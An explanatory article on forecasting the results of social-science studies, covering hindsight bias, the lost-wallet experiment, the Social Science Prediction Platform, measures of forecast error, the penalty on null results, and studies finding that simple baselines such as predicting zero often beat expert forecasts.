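# Forecasting research results, and testing social-science theories against simple baselines

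## Why researchers record predictions before results arrive

Forecasting research results means asking people what a study will find before anyone knows, and later comparing their answers with the outcome. The forecasters may be researchers in the field, policymakers or members of the public, and they fill in a questionnaire called a forecast survey. The practice has become more common in the social sciences. In *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) found 104 papers from 2015 or later that include such predictions, with more than 41,000 forecasters in total. In a related practice, the forecasting tournament, many people or teams predict the same quantities and are scored by the same rule, often alongside simple statistical formulas. Both practices provide evidence about how well experts, and the theories they use, can predict what will happen.

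In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues reported an experiment with lost wallets. Their assistants handed in a wallet 17,303 times at reception counters in banks, hotels, post offices, cultural institutions and public offices, across 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, they claimed to have found it in the street, then left. Each wallet was a transparent case with a key, a grocery list and the owner's business cards. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45, while others held no money. Over all 40 countries, 40% of recipients wrote to the owner within 100 days about wallets without money, and 51% did so about wallets with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried wallets with $94.15, and the rate rose further.

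Cohn and colleagues asked 299 non-experts and 279 academic economists to predict the rates for the United States. The table compares their average predictions with the actual American rates, as Evans and colleagues report them.

| Money in the wallet | Non-experts' prediction | Economists' prediction | Actual US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 69% | 39% |
| $13.45 | 65% | 69% | 57% |
| $94.15 | 55% | 66% | 66% |

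On average, the economists predicted the rate for the fullest wallet exactly but overestimated the rate for the empty one by 30 points. They expected the rate to fall by 3 points from the empty wallet to the fullest, but it rose by 27. The economists disagreed considerably about the direction, with 49% of their predictions falling and 29% rising as the amount of money increased, compared with 64% and 18% of the non-experts' predictions.

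Cohn and colleagues explain the result partly by people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. In their surveys, respondents said that keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when it held more money. Many readers who hear this explanation will find the result natural. *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the abstract and added, "It is easy to say this ex post, but I find this intuitive." The blogger may well have been among the minority who would have predicted the result, but nobody can check because the remark came after the result was known.

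### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. The best-known experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence stating the outcome. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

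Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a Gurka victory a 21.3% chance, while those who read that the Gurkas had won gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over four events. In all of them, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7 if they believed that the British had won and 4.11 if they believed that the Gurkas had.

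The students may have been reasonable to raise their estimates, since an army's victory is some evidence that its chances were good all along. Fischhoff accepts this reasoning for events that recur. To avoid the problem, he next told 80 other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers should not have shifted at all, but they shifted by 9.2 points. In a further experiment, he asked students to guess what others who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than students who had not.

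That last task resembles what happens at academic seminars. *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (Counts, 2019) quotes the economist Stefano DellaVigna on listeners who call out "But we knew this already!" when a speaker presents a new finding. He thinks that in most cases someone would have said the same about the opposite finding. A listener who objects is guessing what the field believed before the result, but already knows the result.

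Researchers also need a written record because people can misremember their own predictions. In a study that Fischhoff summarises, people estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

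Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found a sizeable shift of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original has low replicability. The size of the bias is therefore less certain than one might expect for such a well-known effect. The case for recording predictions does not depend much on the bias, though. Even if every listener at the seminar remembered perfectly, the speaker could not check their claim that "we knew this". A dated forecast makes that check possible for the people who gave it, and it can also show that they did expect the finding.

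### The proposal to collect forecasts systematically

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, argued that social scientists should routinely collect forecasts of research results. Scientists judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, and they change their views in response. Yet social science had no systematic procedure for recording what researchers believed before a study or how much their beliefs changed afterwards. Forecasts fill that gap and also provide data about the forecasters. For example, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, cite work by Vivalt and Aidan Coville in which policymakers overestimated how well programmes would do in randomised trials.

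The proposal also addresses null results, which come from studies that detect no effect. Journals seldom publish them, even when the studies are rigorous, because they seem dull. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt suggest comparing the result with the average expert prediction as well as with zero. Suppose experts expect a school programme to raise attendance by 10 percentage points, and the trial finds an increase of 1 point with a margin of error of 4. The programme may have had no effect, but the experts have still learned that the effect is smaller than they predicted. In *Forecasting Research Results*, a talk on the project, Vivalt imagines the researcher telling a journal, "You thought there would be an effect and there isn't one."

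The value of comparing results with forecasts depends on who made the forecasts. If the forecasters knew little, nearly any result will differ from their average, and the difference will reflect their lack of knowledge more than anything about the finding. Evans and colleagues report that results differ significantly from the mean forecast more often than they differ from zero. This could be because researchers learn a lot from studies or because the forecasts were poor, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which. They also list strategic incentives among the caveats. For example, a researcher who wants a surprising result has a reason to survey people who will predict it incorrectly.

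Recording predictions can also help researchers design studies by showing them which ideas to test. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt imagine a team that has a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three. If the team has kept its members' forecasts for some years, it knows who tends to be right. It can give those people's predictions more weight, and drop the ideas that look hopeless or pick those it would learn most from testing. The three economists set up a website, the Social Science Prediction Platform, to make such records possible.

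Vivalt acknowledges in the talk that researchers run randomised trials because intuition is often wrong, but she argues that intuitive forecasts are still useful because trials are scarce. A researcher would be lucky to find five studies of the same intervention, and hundreds of features of the setting might matter, so no statistical model can work out which ones do. In her earlier work, predictions of a new study's effect from a database of past evaluations were typically off by more than 100% of the effect. People who know the setting may do better than that, and their forecasts need only be somewhat informative to be useful. When a listener asked about cases where intuition points in exactly the wrong direction, as it did or nearly did with the lost wallets, she said her hunch was that people are right more often than not, and that the platform should make it possible to measure this.

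### How to measure a forecast's error

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with a control group. In the American wallet experiment, adding $94.15 raised the return rate from 39% to 66%, a treatment effect of 27 percentage points.

Effects measured in percentage points are hard to compare with effects on test scores or income. Researchers therefore often divide an effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies, and report the result in standard-deviation units (SD). If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a course adds 3 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. Effects in real programmes are often smaller. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt cite an average of 0.12 SD over 635 results from development programmes. Their own forecasters predicted an average of 0.16 SD for three trials still under way.

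The absolute error of a forecast is the distance between the forecast and the result. The economists predicted 69% for the empty wallet and the actual rate was 39%, so the absolute error was 30 points. The squared error is that number multiplied by itself, here 900, so large misses count much more heavily. The two measures can rank forecasters differently. The economists missed the three wallet rates by 30, 12 and 0 points, which gives a mean absolute error of 14 and a mean squared error of 348. A forecaster who missed all three by 16 points would have a higher mean absolute error, 16, but a lower mean squared error, 256.

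An error of 14 points is hard to judge without knowing how well someone could do with no knowledge of the subject. Researchers can estimate this with a naive baseline, which is a prediction made by a simple rule, such as "no effect", the historical average, or the last value carried forward. For the $94.15 wallet, the true effect was 27 points, so a prediction of "no effect" is off by 27. The economists' average forecast of minus 3 was off by 30, and the non-experts' average of minus 18 was off by 45. Both groups would have done better by predicting no effect. But this is a single experiment, and it became famous partly because people had failed to predict it, so it doesn't show how well forecasters usually do.

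An aggregate forecast is the mean or median of many people's forecasts of one quantity. If three people predict 50, 60 and 85 and the truth is 62, their mean of 65 misses by 3, while the individual forecasts miss by about 12 on average. Averaging helps here because one person is too high and the others are too low. It does not remove an error that most people share, which is why asking 279 economists did not correct the prediction for the empty wallet.

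A forecaster who gives probabilities is well calibrated if, out of 100 findings that she gives a 70% chance of holding up, about 70 do. The usual check is a calibration plot. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, for instance, sorts experts' past predictions into bands (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares the average prediction in each band with how often the predicted events happened. A well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell a solid finding from a weak one, because if half of all findings hold up, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated.

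### Predicting an experiment and predicting a trend

The wallet forecasts were about the result of one study. In tournaments, forecasters usually predict the course of a social trend, or how particular lives or conflicts will turn out. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues describe how social scientists fared in one such tournament, the Forecasting Collaborative, in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. There are several reasons to doubt that the two kinds of forecast test the same skill.

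An experiment compares two groups at the same time and place, so anything that affects both equally drops out of the comparison, and a forecaster has to predict only the effect. If a recession had made Americans 10 percentage points less likely to return a wallet, with or without money in it, adding money would still have raised the return rate by 27 points, but an otherwise accurate forecast of the rate itself would have been 10 points too high. Average return rates ranged from 14% in one country to 76% in another, yet adding money raised the rate by about the same amount in countries with low rates as in countries with high ones. Knowing the effect in one country would have helped a forecaster predict the effect in the next, but hardly at all to predict its return rate. Not every effect is this stable, as Vivalt's figure of more than 100% shows.

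Theories in social science also tend to be about single causes. An economist may have good grounds for thinking that higher unemployment lowers trust in government. But to forecast trust next year, she also needs to know how unemployment will change, what else will affect trust, and how large each effect will be, so she can be right about the cause and still get the trend wrong. Conversely, someone who extends last year's line on a chart may do well in a forecasting tournament but be unable to predict what an experiment will find.

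Many social trends move slowly, and for these, a baseline that simply repeats the last value is hard to beat. If an approval rating typically changes by half a point from one month to the next, this baseline is off by about half a point, and an expert has almost no room to improve on it. A baseline of "no effect" is easier to beat when researchers have picked a treatment because they expect it to work. With the same knowledge of human behaviour, a team could therefore beat its baseline in one setting and do worse than the baseline in the other.

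Neither kind of score is a direct test of a theory. Cohn and colleagues note that the classic economic model of self-interest implies that people will return fewer wallets as the money in them grows. The actual return rates are evidence against that model. The economists' poor forecasts are much weaker evidence against it, because the economists did not simply apply the model. On average, they predicted that return rates would barely change as the money increased, and more than a quarter of them expected the rates to rise.

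## How forecast surveys are run and what the forecasts are used for

Researchers who want forecasts of their study's results can email a questionnaire to colleagues or, since July 2020, post one on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which DellaVigna and Vivalt run with the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS). Posting and answering are free. Of the 104 papers that Evans and colleagues reviewed, 24 recruited forecasters through the platform.

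### One survey from posting to results

In July 2025, the platform's directors used it to ask people to predict how accurate its forecasters had been on the first 100 projects (DellaVigna and Vivalt 2025, *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*).

To post a survey like this, a team follows the steps in the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Forecasting Survey Guide*. It uploads a questionnaire built in the survey software Qualtrics and fills in a registration form with an abstract, the expected completion time and a closing date. The team must also state whether it has collected its data, whether it has pre-registered its main outcomes (recorded in advance which results it will examine), and when it expects results. Platform staff then approve the survey.

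The team also picks one or more key questions, usually about the study's main outcome. For each one, it records the units and whether forecasters are predicting a causal effect or something else, such as an average. Staff later ask the team to report the actual result for every key question.

Forecasters first read a one- or two-page description of the study, which should cover the participants, the sample size, how the researchers assign people to groups, the intervention and the timeline. They then learn how the researchers measure the outcome, and make their predictions. Unless the team opts out, forecasters also say how confident they are and whether they have done research on the topic or in the same setting. In the July 2025 survey, they learned that the data covered more than 53,000 forecasts and that results were available for 66 of the 100 projects. That survey took about 10 minutes,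 in line with the staff's advice to stay within 10 to 15.

Each person answers the survey alone. The directors of the Social Science Prediction Platform also considered prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. According to the platform's *FAQ*, they chose surveys because traders in a market can see each other's best guesses, which could bias their own.

The July survey closed on 8 August 2025. After a survey closes, the team can download the forecasts. Once the team has uploaded its results, forecasters can compare their predictions with the outcome and with the average prediction. The platform also records when forecasts came in, which Hoeberling, a programme manager at BITSS, considers one of its benefits. Later that year, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) published the answers to the July survey in *Forecasting Social Science*. They reported that forecasters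 overestimate effects on average, but that the average forecast is quite predictive of the actual effect. They could compare forecasts with results for only 66 projects, because the platform depends on teams to finish their studies and report back.

### Who answers, and what they earn

The Social Science Prediction Platform set up a paid panel of graduate students, faculty and other researchers in 2023 to get enough responses to its surveys. The platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* gives the terms for the second version. Members receive $200 for each six months in which they answer at least 80% of the surveys, or roughly 15 to 25 projects. Those who complete a full year and rank in the top half for accuracy receive another $300. A member can therefore earn $400 of the possible $700 without being accurate, though the platform may disqualify people who don't engage seriously with the surveys.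 DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Apply to join the SSPP Forecasting Panel!* (2026) invited applications for a third version until August 2026.

Some teams add their own rewards. Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Training Survey*, offered a fixed payment, subject to a 5% lottery, for forecasts that fell within set bounds of the result. This kind of reward can change what a careful forecaster should answer. Suppose she thinks a programme has a 70% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of raising test scores by 0.5 SD. On average, she expects an effect of 0.15 SD. If the bounds are narrow, she has a 70% chance of qualifying for the payment if she answers zero and no chance if she answers 0.15 SD. Researchers who want forecasters to report the average they expect need to reward that answer, for example with a payment that rises as the squared error falls.

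Forecasters can also compete for a place on a public leaderboard of the ten most accurate, which names them only if they agree. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Newsletters* announced updates every two months and told teams that a survey typically receives 50 responses thanks to the panel.

To attract studies, the Social Science Prediction Platform has an arrangement with the *Journal of Development Economics*. In the journal's pre-results review, referees judge a study's question and methods before anyone knows the findings, and the journal can accept it on that basis. The journal's guidelines encourage authors whose studies pass this review to post them on the platform before outcome data are available. The Russell Sage Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also agreed to have their new grant holders invited to post surveys. The platform reached 100 projects in January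 2025. By mid-2026, it listed 150 studies, 76,313 predictions and 442 active forecasters.

### Does the design of the questionnaire change the answers?

Before the platform opened, DellaVigna and colleagues tested whether details of a questionnaire affect forecasts. They used three trials that the *Journal of Development Economics* had accepted through pre-results review, so nobody knew the results:

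- In Mozambique, community workers visited households with orphaned and vulnerable children. Forecasters predicted the effect on whether anyone in the household had taken an HIV test in the past year.
- In Rwanda, teachers received training for a compulsory entrepreneurship course. Forecasters predicted the effects on dropout, on students' business activity and on test scores.
- In Burkina Faso, poor households received cash, cash and assets, or cash, assets and nutrition support. Forecasters predicted the effect of each package on spending on food and on health.

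The team recruited 106 people through research organisations, a university mailing list, Twitter and the trials' authors, and collected 772 predictions. Forecasters saw the average and standard deviation of each outcome in a reference group. The team randomly varied four features of the questionnaire. The table gives the average forecast for each version, in standard deviations.

| Feature | First version | Average forecast | Second version | Average forecast |
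|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect in a worked example | 0.1 SD | 0.16 | 0.3 SD | 0.17 |
| Units of the answer | Raw units | 0.16 | SD | 0.17 |
| Way of answering | Typed number | 0.16 | Slider | 0.17 |
| Range of the slider | −0.5 to 0.5 SD | 0.12 | −1 to 1 SD | 0.21 |

Only the slider's range made a clear difference. Forecasters with the wider slider predicted effects 0.09 SD larger, which is more than half the average forecast. Their forecasts were higher across the whole distribution, and only one person with the narrow slider chose its maximum of 0.5 SD, so the difference did not arise just because the narrow slider cut off large answers. Forecasters may have taken the range as a hint about what was plausible, or it may have anchored their answers without their noticing.

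Typed numbers and sliders gave similar averages, but the slider average of 0.17 combines a low figure from narrow sliders with a high one from wide sliders. If all the sliders had been narrow, typed answers would have looked higher by comparison. DellaVigna and colleagues advise researchers who want to compare forecasts across studies to keep the slider range the same.

They also suggest that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for similar projects. For HIV testing, the 73 forecasts averaged 0.23 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasters, so it would be about 0.05 SD with 15 forecasters and 0.03 SD with 30. Forecasters disagreed about twice as much on the Rwandan test scores, so the uncertainty with 15 of them would be about 0.09 SD. These figures cover only uncertainty about what such forecasters believe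 on average, and adding more forecasters would not correct an error they share.

### Using a forecast as the null hypothesis

Researchers usually test a result against the null hypothesis that the true effect is zero. They divide the estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance if they repeated the study. If the answer is above about 2 or below about −2, they call the result statistically significant. The same test works with any other benchmark, including the average forecast:

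distance in standard errors = (estimate − benchmark) ÷ standard error

Suppose a trial estimates an effect of 0.02 SD with a standard error of 0.03. The estimate is 0.7 standard errors from zero, so most researchers would call it a null result. But if experts predicted 0.15 SD on average, the estimate is 4.3 standard errors below their forecast, which is strong evidence against an effect that large.

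The test also separates informative null results from imprecise ones. If the standard error were 0.10, the same estimate would be 0.2 standard errors from zero and 1.3 from the forecast. The trial could then rule out neither value, so the experts would have little reason to change their minds.

The distance of 4.3 standard errors does not include the uncertainty in the average forecast, which arises because a different group of experts would have given a somewhat different average. If 25 people made the forecasts and their answers had a standard deviation of 0.18, the average has a standard error of 0.036. Combining this with the trial's standard error gives 0.047, which reduces the distance to 2.8 standard errors. The result still differs significantly from the forecast.

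Even when a result differs significantly from the average forecast, some forecasters may have predicted it. If those 25 forecasts followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the forecasters would have predicted 0.02 SD or less. Readers can't see this disagreement when authors report only the average.

The design of a forecast survey can determine whether a result counts as a surprise. In an experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues, forecasters given a narrow slider predicted an average effect of 0.12 SD, while those given a wide slider predicted 0.21 SD. If a trial found an effect of 0.12 SD with a standard error of 0.04, the result would match the narrow-slider forecast but fall more than 2 standard errors below the wide-slider forecast. Researchers who had used the wide slider could therefore call the result a surprise.

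Evans and colleagues found that results differ significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero, whether they treat the average as exact or allow for its uncertainty. Poor forecasts could produce the same pattern, so a more direct measure of what people learn is how far a result changes their beliefs. Suppose a reader expects an effect of 0.15 SD, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for her uncertainty, and then reads the trial that found 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. Bayes' rule weights each number by its precision. Her new best guess is about 0.03, close to the trial's estimate, because that estimate was much more precise than her expectation. Evans and colleagues found that almost no papers report beliefs both before and after a result.

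Development economists already use forecasts as benchmarks in simpler ways. David McKenzie and Edward Miguel give several examples in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* (Both sit on the platform's advisory board.) McKenzie and co-authors tested three ways to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia and found smaller effects than experts had predicted. Miguel and co-authors studied housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan and found no effect, or even a negative one, on some primary outcomes. The effects were typically smaller than the predictions but overlapped with them, so the disagreement was milder than in the worked example. In Sierra Leone, another team compared three ways of paying community health workers and their supervisors, and the most successful was not the one most forecasters had picked.

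McKenzie and Miguel add that forecasts can lead a team to change its plans before a trial starts. If nearly everyone expects the intervention to have no effect, the team can strengthen it or enlarge the sample. DellaVigna and Vivalt have since examined how to use forecasts when choosing a sample size.

### The null-result penalty

One hope behind the platform was that forecasts would help researchers publish null results. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) tested this on economists in *The Null Result Penalty*. They invited 14,087 researchers at 200 leading institutions to take a survey, and 480 completed it. Each respondent read four short descriptions of hypothetical studies, loosely adapted from real ones, and estimated the chance that a particular journal would publish each study.

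One description covered a trial in Texas that gave $8,000 in aid to students from low-income families. Some economists read that the aid had raised the share of students completing a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points, while others read that the increase was 1.1 points. The sample size and the standard error of 2.9 points were the same in both versions, so only the 6.6-point effect was statistically significant.

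On average, the economists rated studies with null results as 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published (roughly 43% instead of 57%). They also rated these studies as less important and of lower quality. The penalty was similar among PhD students and journal editors, so inexperience doesn't explain it.

Chopra and colleagues also randomly varied whether the descriptions included an expert forecast. A third included none, a third included a forecast close to zero, and a third included a forecast of a large effect. For the Texas trial, the two forecasts were 0.2 and 5.7 points, each an average over 24 experts. The forecast of a large effect increased the penalty for null results by 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4), whereas it should have reduced the penalty if readers valued surprising null results. A forecast near zero made no significant difference. The 2024 *Economic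 Journal* version also reports a larger penalty when experts predict a large effect.

This is discouraging for the proposal, but a forecast should help most when a null result is precise enough to contradict it, and the one in the Texas example was not. The estimate of 1.1 has a standard error of 2.9, so it is only 1.6 standard errors below the forecast of 5.7. The trial could rule out neither zero nor the experts' prediction, so readers had reason to be unimpressed by it. A fairer test would use a null result that does contradict the forecast, and would tell readers so. The economists were also guessing what journals would do, and only 3.4% of those invited took part.

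Still, the penalty is probably not just a sensible response to weak evidence. In a second experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 graduate students and early-career researchers to rate how precisely each study had estimated its main result. They rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the standard errors were identical. A forecast may not do much to help readers who confuse a small effect with an imprecise estimate. Chopra and colleagues think pre-results review is more promising, because the journal then decides whether to publish before there is a result to penalise.

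### The incentive to make a result look surprising

Authors can make a result look surprising by choosing forecasters who will predict badly. They can also do so through their choices about whether and when to commission forecasts and how to design the questionnaire. For example, an author who already knows that her effect is small could give forecasters a wide slider to encourage larger predictions.

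When researchers collect forecasts may matter most. In slides marked as very preliminary, Evans and colleagues reported that a large fraction of researchers collect forecasts after seeing their own findings. They also reported that effects clustered more closely around zero in studies whose authors had not pre-registered before seeing the results. Evans and colleagues conjecture that authors seek out forecasts when they have a null result to explain, and that forecasters don't allow for this.

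Selection of this kind can make good forecasters look inaccurate. Suppose ten teams run similar trials, and five find an effect of 0.05 SD while the other five find 0.25 SD. Forecasters who predict 0.15 SD for each trial are right on average. But if only the teams with small effects commission forecasts, every published comparison will show experts overestimating by 0.10 SD, and each result will seem surprising. This could partly explain the high rejection rate for average forecasts. However, the clustering around zero doesn't prove that authors acted strategically, because the studies may have differed in other ways.

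The null-result penalty could lead authors to report forecasts selectively. If a forecast of a large effect makes a null result harder to publish, an author with a null result might prefer to leave that forecast out. An author who finds a large effect that nobody predicted has more reason to include the forecast. Readers would then see an unrepresentative set of forecasts, even if every team collected them honestly and on time.

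The platform makes some of this harder. It records when forecasts come in, requires the team to choose its key questions when it posts the survey, and has a panel of forecasters the team did not pick. Platform staff also advise teams to collect forecasts before they know their results, unless they specified the outcomes in advance, so that surveys don't over-represent unusual findings. But the platform relies on teams to say when they will know their results. Pre-results review gives stronger protection, because the journal accepts the study before anyone can tell whether the result is surprising. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to collect forecasts for studies under pre-results review, but does not require it.

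## How well people predict the results of experiments

Comparing a new result with a forecast is informative only if the forecasters knew something about the subject. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) tests how much researchers know by comparing their predictions with the results of a large online experiment. DellaVigna and Vivalt later did the same for dozens of studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform.

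### An experiment on effort

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. For 10 minutes they alternately pressed "a" and "b" on a keyboard, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone earned $1 for taking part. The last paragraph of the instructions came in 18 versions, called treatments. Some workers could earn a bonus for every 100 points, at various rates and sometimes paid later. Others earned money for a charity or read about how other workers had done. Nearly 10,000 people took part, about 550 per treatment, so chance had little influence on the average scores.

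DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 researchers, mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, and 208 of them gave a full set of forecasts. The researchers first saw the average scores for no bonus and for bonuses of 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. They then predicted the scores in the other 15 treatments. Five randomly chosen forecasters received $1,000 minus an amount that rose with their mean squared error.

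The average of the 208 forecasts missed the actual score by 93 points, or about 5%. Its correlation with the actual scores was 0.77, where 1 would mean that forecasts and results lie on a straight rising line. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

On a typical treatment, 37% of the experts beat the average forecast, but they were rarely the same experts from one treatment to the next. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the forecasts of random groups of five experts, the typical error fell from 169 points for a single expert to 114. With groups of 20 it was 99.

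### Rank, citations and field

In this experiment, academic credentials would not have helped someone choose a single person to ask for a forecast. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the experts. Researchers with more citations made larger errors, although this relationship was no longer statistically significant once DellaVigna and Pope controlled for rank and field.

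Knowledge of the topic didn't help either. Experts who had written a paper about delayed payments, for example, were no better at predicting the results of treatments with delayed payments. The data are precise enough to rule out an improvement of even 8 points, or 5% of the average error. Experts who had used MTurk in their own research were no more accurate than those who hadn't. These results surprised the experts, who had expected highly cited colleagues to do better and PhD students to do worse.

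These comparisons are between people who go to the same conferences and read much of the same literature, so their knowledge may have differed little. The gaps were wider outside academia. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, MBA students were clearly less accurate, and MTurk workers did much worse.

But the non-experts ranked the treatments just as well. DellaVigna and Pope measured this with the rank correlation, which is 1 if a forecaster orders all the treatments correctly and about 0 if she orders them at random. Individual professors and MTurk workers both scored about 0.4 on average. The average forecast of the MTurk workers scored 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average forecast. With only 15 treatments to rank, that gap may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that experts are better at ranking.

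This is because non-experts underestimated how hard people would work. A quarter of the MTurk forecasters put the average score at least 200 points too low, even though they had seen three actual scores. If three treatments produce 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 points, and a forecaster predicts 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700, she is off by 300 points each time but still ranks the treatments correctly.

Past accuracy predicted a forecaster's accuracy better than credentials did. Among non-experts, a forecaster whose error on one treatment was 100 points smaller than another's also had errors about 30 points smaller on the other treatments. Among experts, the difference was only 9 points. DellaVigna and Pope used signs like this to select the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group was 15% more accurate than the experts.

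### One hundred projects on the prediction platform

The effort experiment used a single, rather artificial task. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 100 projects on topics ranging from cash transfers to voter mobilisation. The projects contain 1,482 key questions. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, about 34,000 of them on questions with known results.

The main finding is that forecasters overestimate treatment effects, but their average forecast is quite predictive of the actual effect. Both can be true because a set of forecasts can be too high throughout and still show which effects are larger. If forecasters predict 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 SD for three programmes whose actual effects are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.14 SD, every forecast is at least twice the actual effect, but a reader who knew that forecasters overestimate could still learn a great deal from them.

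The results on expertise resemble those of the effort experiment. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, though DellaVigna and Vivalt called the difference slight in an earlier version of the paper. Expertise in a study's own field did not increase accuracy. Academics may do better because they have a better sense of how large effects usually are, which they can learn in any field. Detailed knowledge of a topic may not help because it makes it easier to think of reasons why a treatment should work. This explanation is a guess that the comparison doesn't test.

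The platform's paid panel was more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone was not enough. Panel members chose to apply and earn money for taking part, so they may differ from other users in both ability and motivation. The effort experiment provides some evidence on motivation. DellaVigna and Pope offered one group of MTurk forecasters up to $5 each for accuracy, and they did no better than earlier groups, who had only been entered in a lottery. If paying academics for accuracy doesn't improve their forecasts either, the panel's advantage comes mainly from who joins it.

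Confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) wrote, when announcing the paper, that most of the literature finds otherwise and that overconfident individuals drive the result. In the effort experiment, more confident students and MTurk workers were more accurate. But the two studies measured confidence differently. DellaVigna and Pope asked people how many of their 15 forecasts would fall within 100 points of the truth, which makes them think about a specific margin of error. A team has no good reason to expect better forecasts from giving more weight to its most confident members.

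People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identify a group of "superforecasters", a term the psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized for people who are consistently good at predicting world events. Some of this group's advantage may come from caution. When most people predict effects that are too large, anyone who habitually predicts small ones will look skilled in study after study. A fair test would correct everyone's forecasts for optimism before comparing their accuracy.

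These findings come from the two-thirds of projects that have results. If teams with disappointing results are slower to finish and report, including the missing projects would make forecasters look even more optimistic.

### When a forecast of zero does better

Bowen (2022) reaches a harsher verdict in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. He compared simple rules with forecasts that other researchers had collected. One of his five studies concerned replications of published findings. Three others tested nudges, small changes to messages or choices meant to influence behaviour. For these, the rule was that no nudge has any effect.

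Two of the three were megastudies, experiments that test many treatments at once on the same population. In 2021, Milkman and colleagues reported on 53 ways to encourage members of the 24 Hour Fitness chain to visit the gym more often during a four-week programme, and asked 90 practitioners from behavioural-science companies to predict the effects. In 2022, Milkman and colleagues tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine, and had 24 professors and graduate students forecast the results. The third study, by DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, covered 126 trials by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. A group of 237 people predicted the results of 14 of these trials.

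| | Gym visits per week | Flu vaccinations per 100 people | Nudge-unit trials, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted effect | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.98 |
| Average actual effect | 0.17 | 2.1 | 1.61 |
| Mean squared error of individual forecasters | 6.02 | 64.24 | 54.59 |
| Mean squared error of predicting zero | 0.03 | 4.80 | 7.48 |

Predicting zero effect was much more accurate than the forecasts in all three. The practitioners expected the average gym treatment to add two and a half visits a week, but it added one visit every six weeks. They significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 treatments.

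Informative forecasts can be less accurate than a guess of zero if they are too high. When an effect is positive, zero is closer than any forecast that is more than double the true effect. A forecaster who predicts 5 when the effect is 2 misses by 3, while a guess of zero misses by 2. In each of the three nudge studies, the average prediction was more than double the average effect.

Bowen scored individuals, and the effort experiment shows that averages can be much better. How much averaging helps depends on where the error comes from:

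mean squared error of individuals = mean squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts around that average

Averaging removes only the last term. The average's own error remains, and it is at least as large as the square of the average overestimate. In the gym study, the average overestimate was 2.32 visits, or 5.4 when squared, so nearly all of the 6.02 was error the practitioners shared. In the flu study, the squared overestimate was only 5.8 out of 64.24. Most of the rest probably came from disagreement among the 24 forecasters, some of whom must have made very large predictions.

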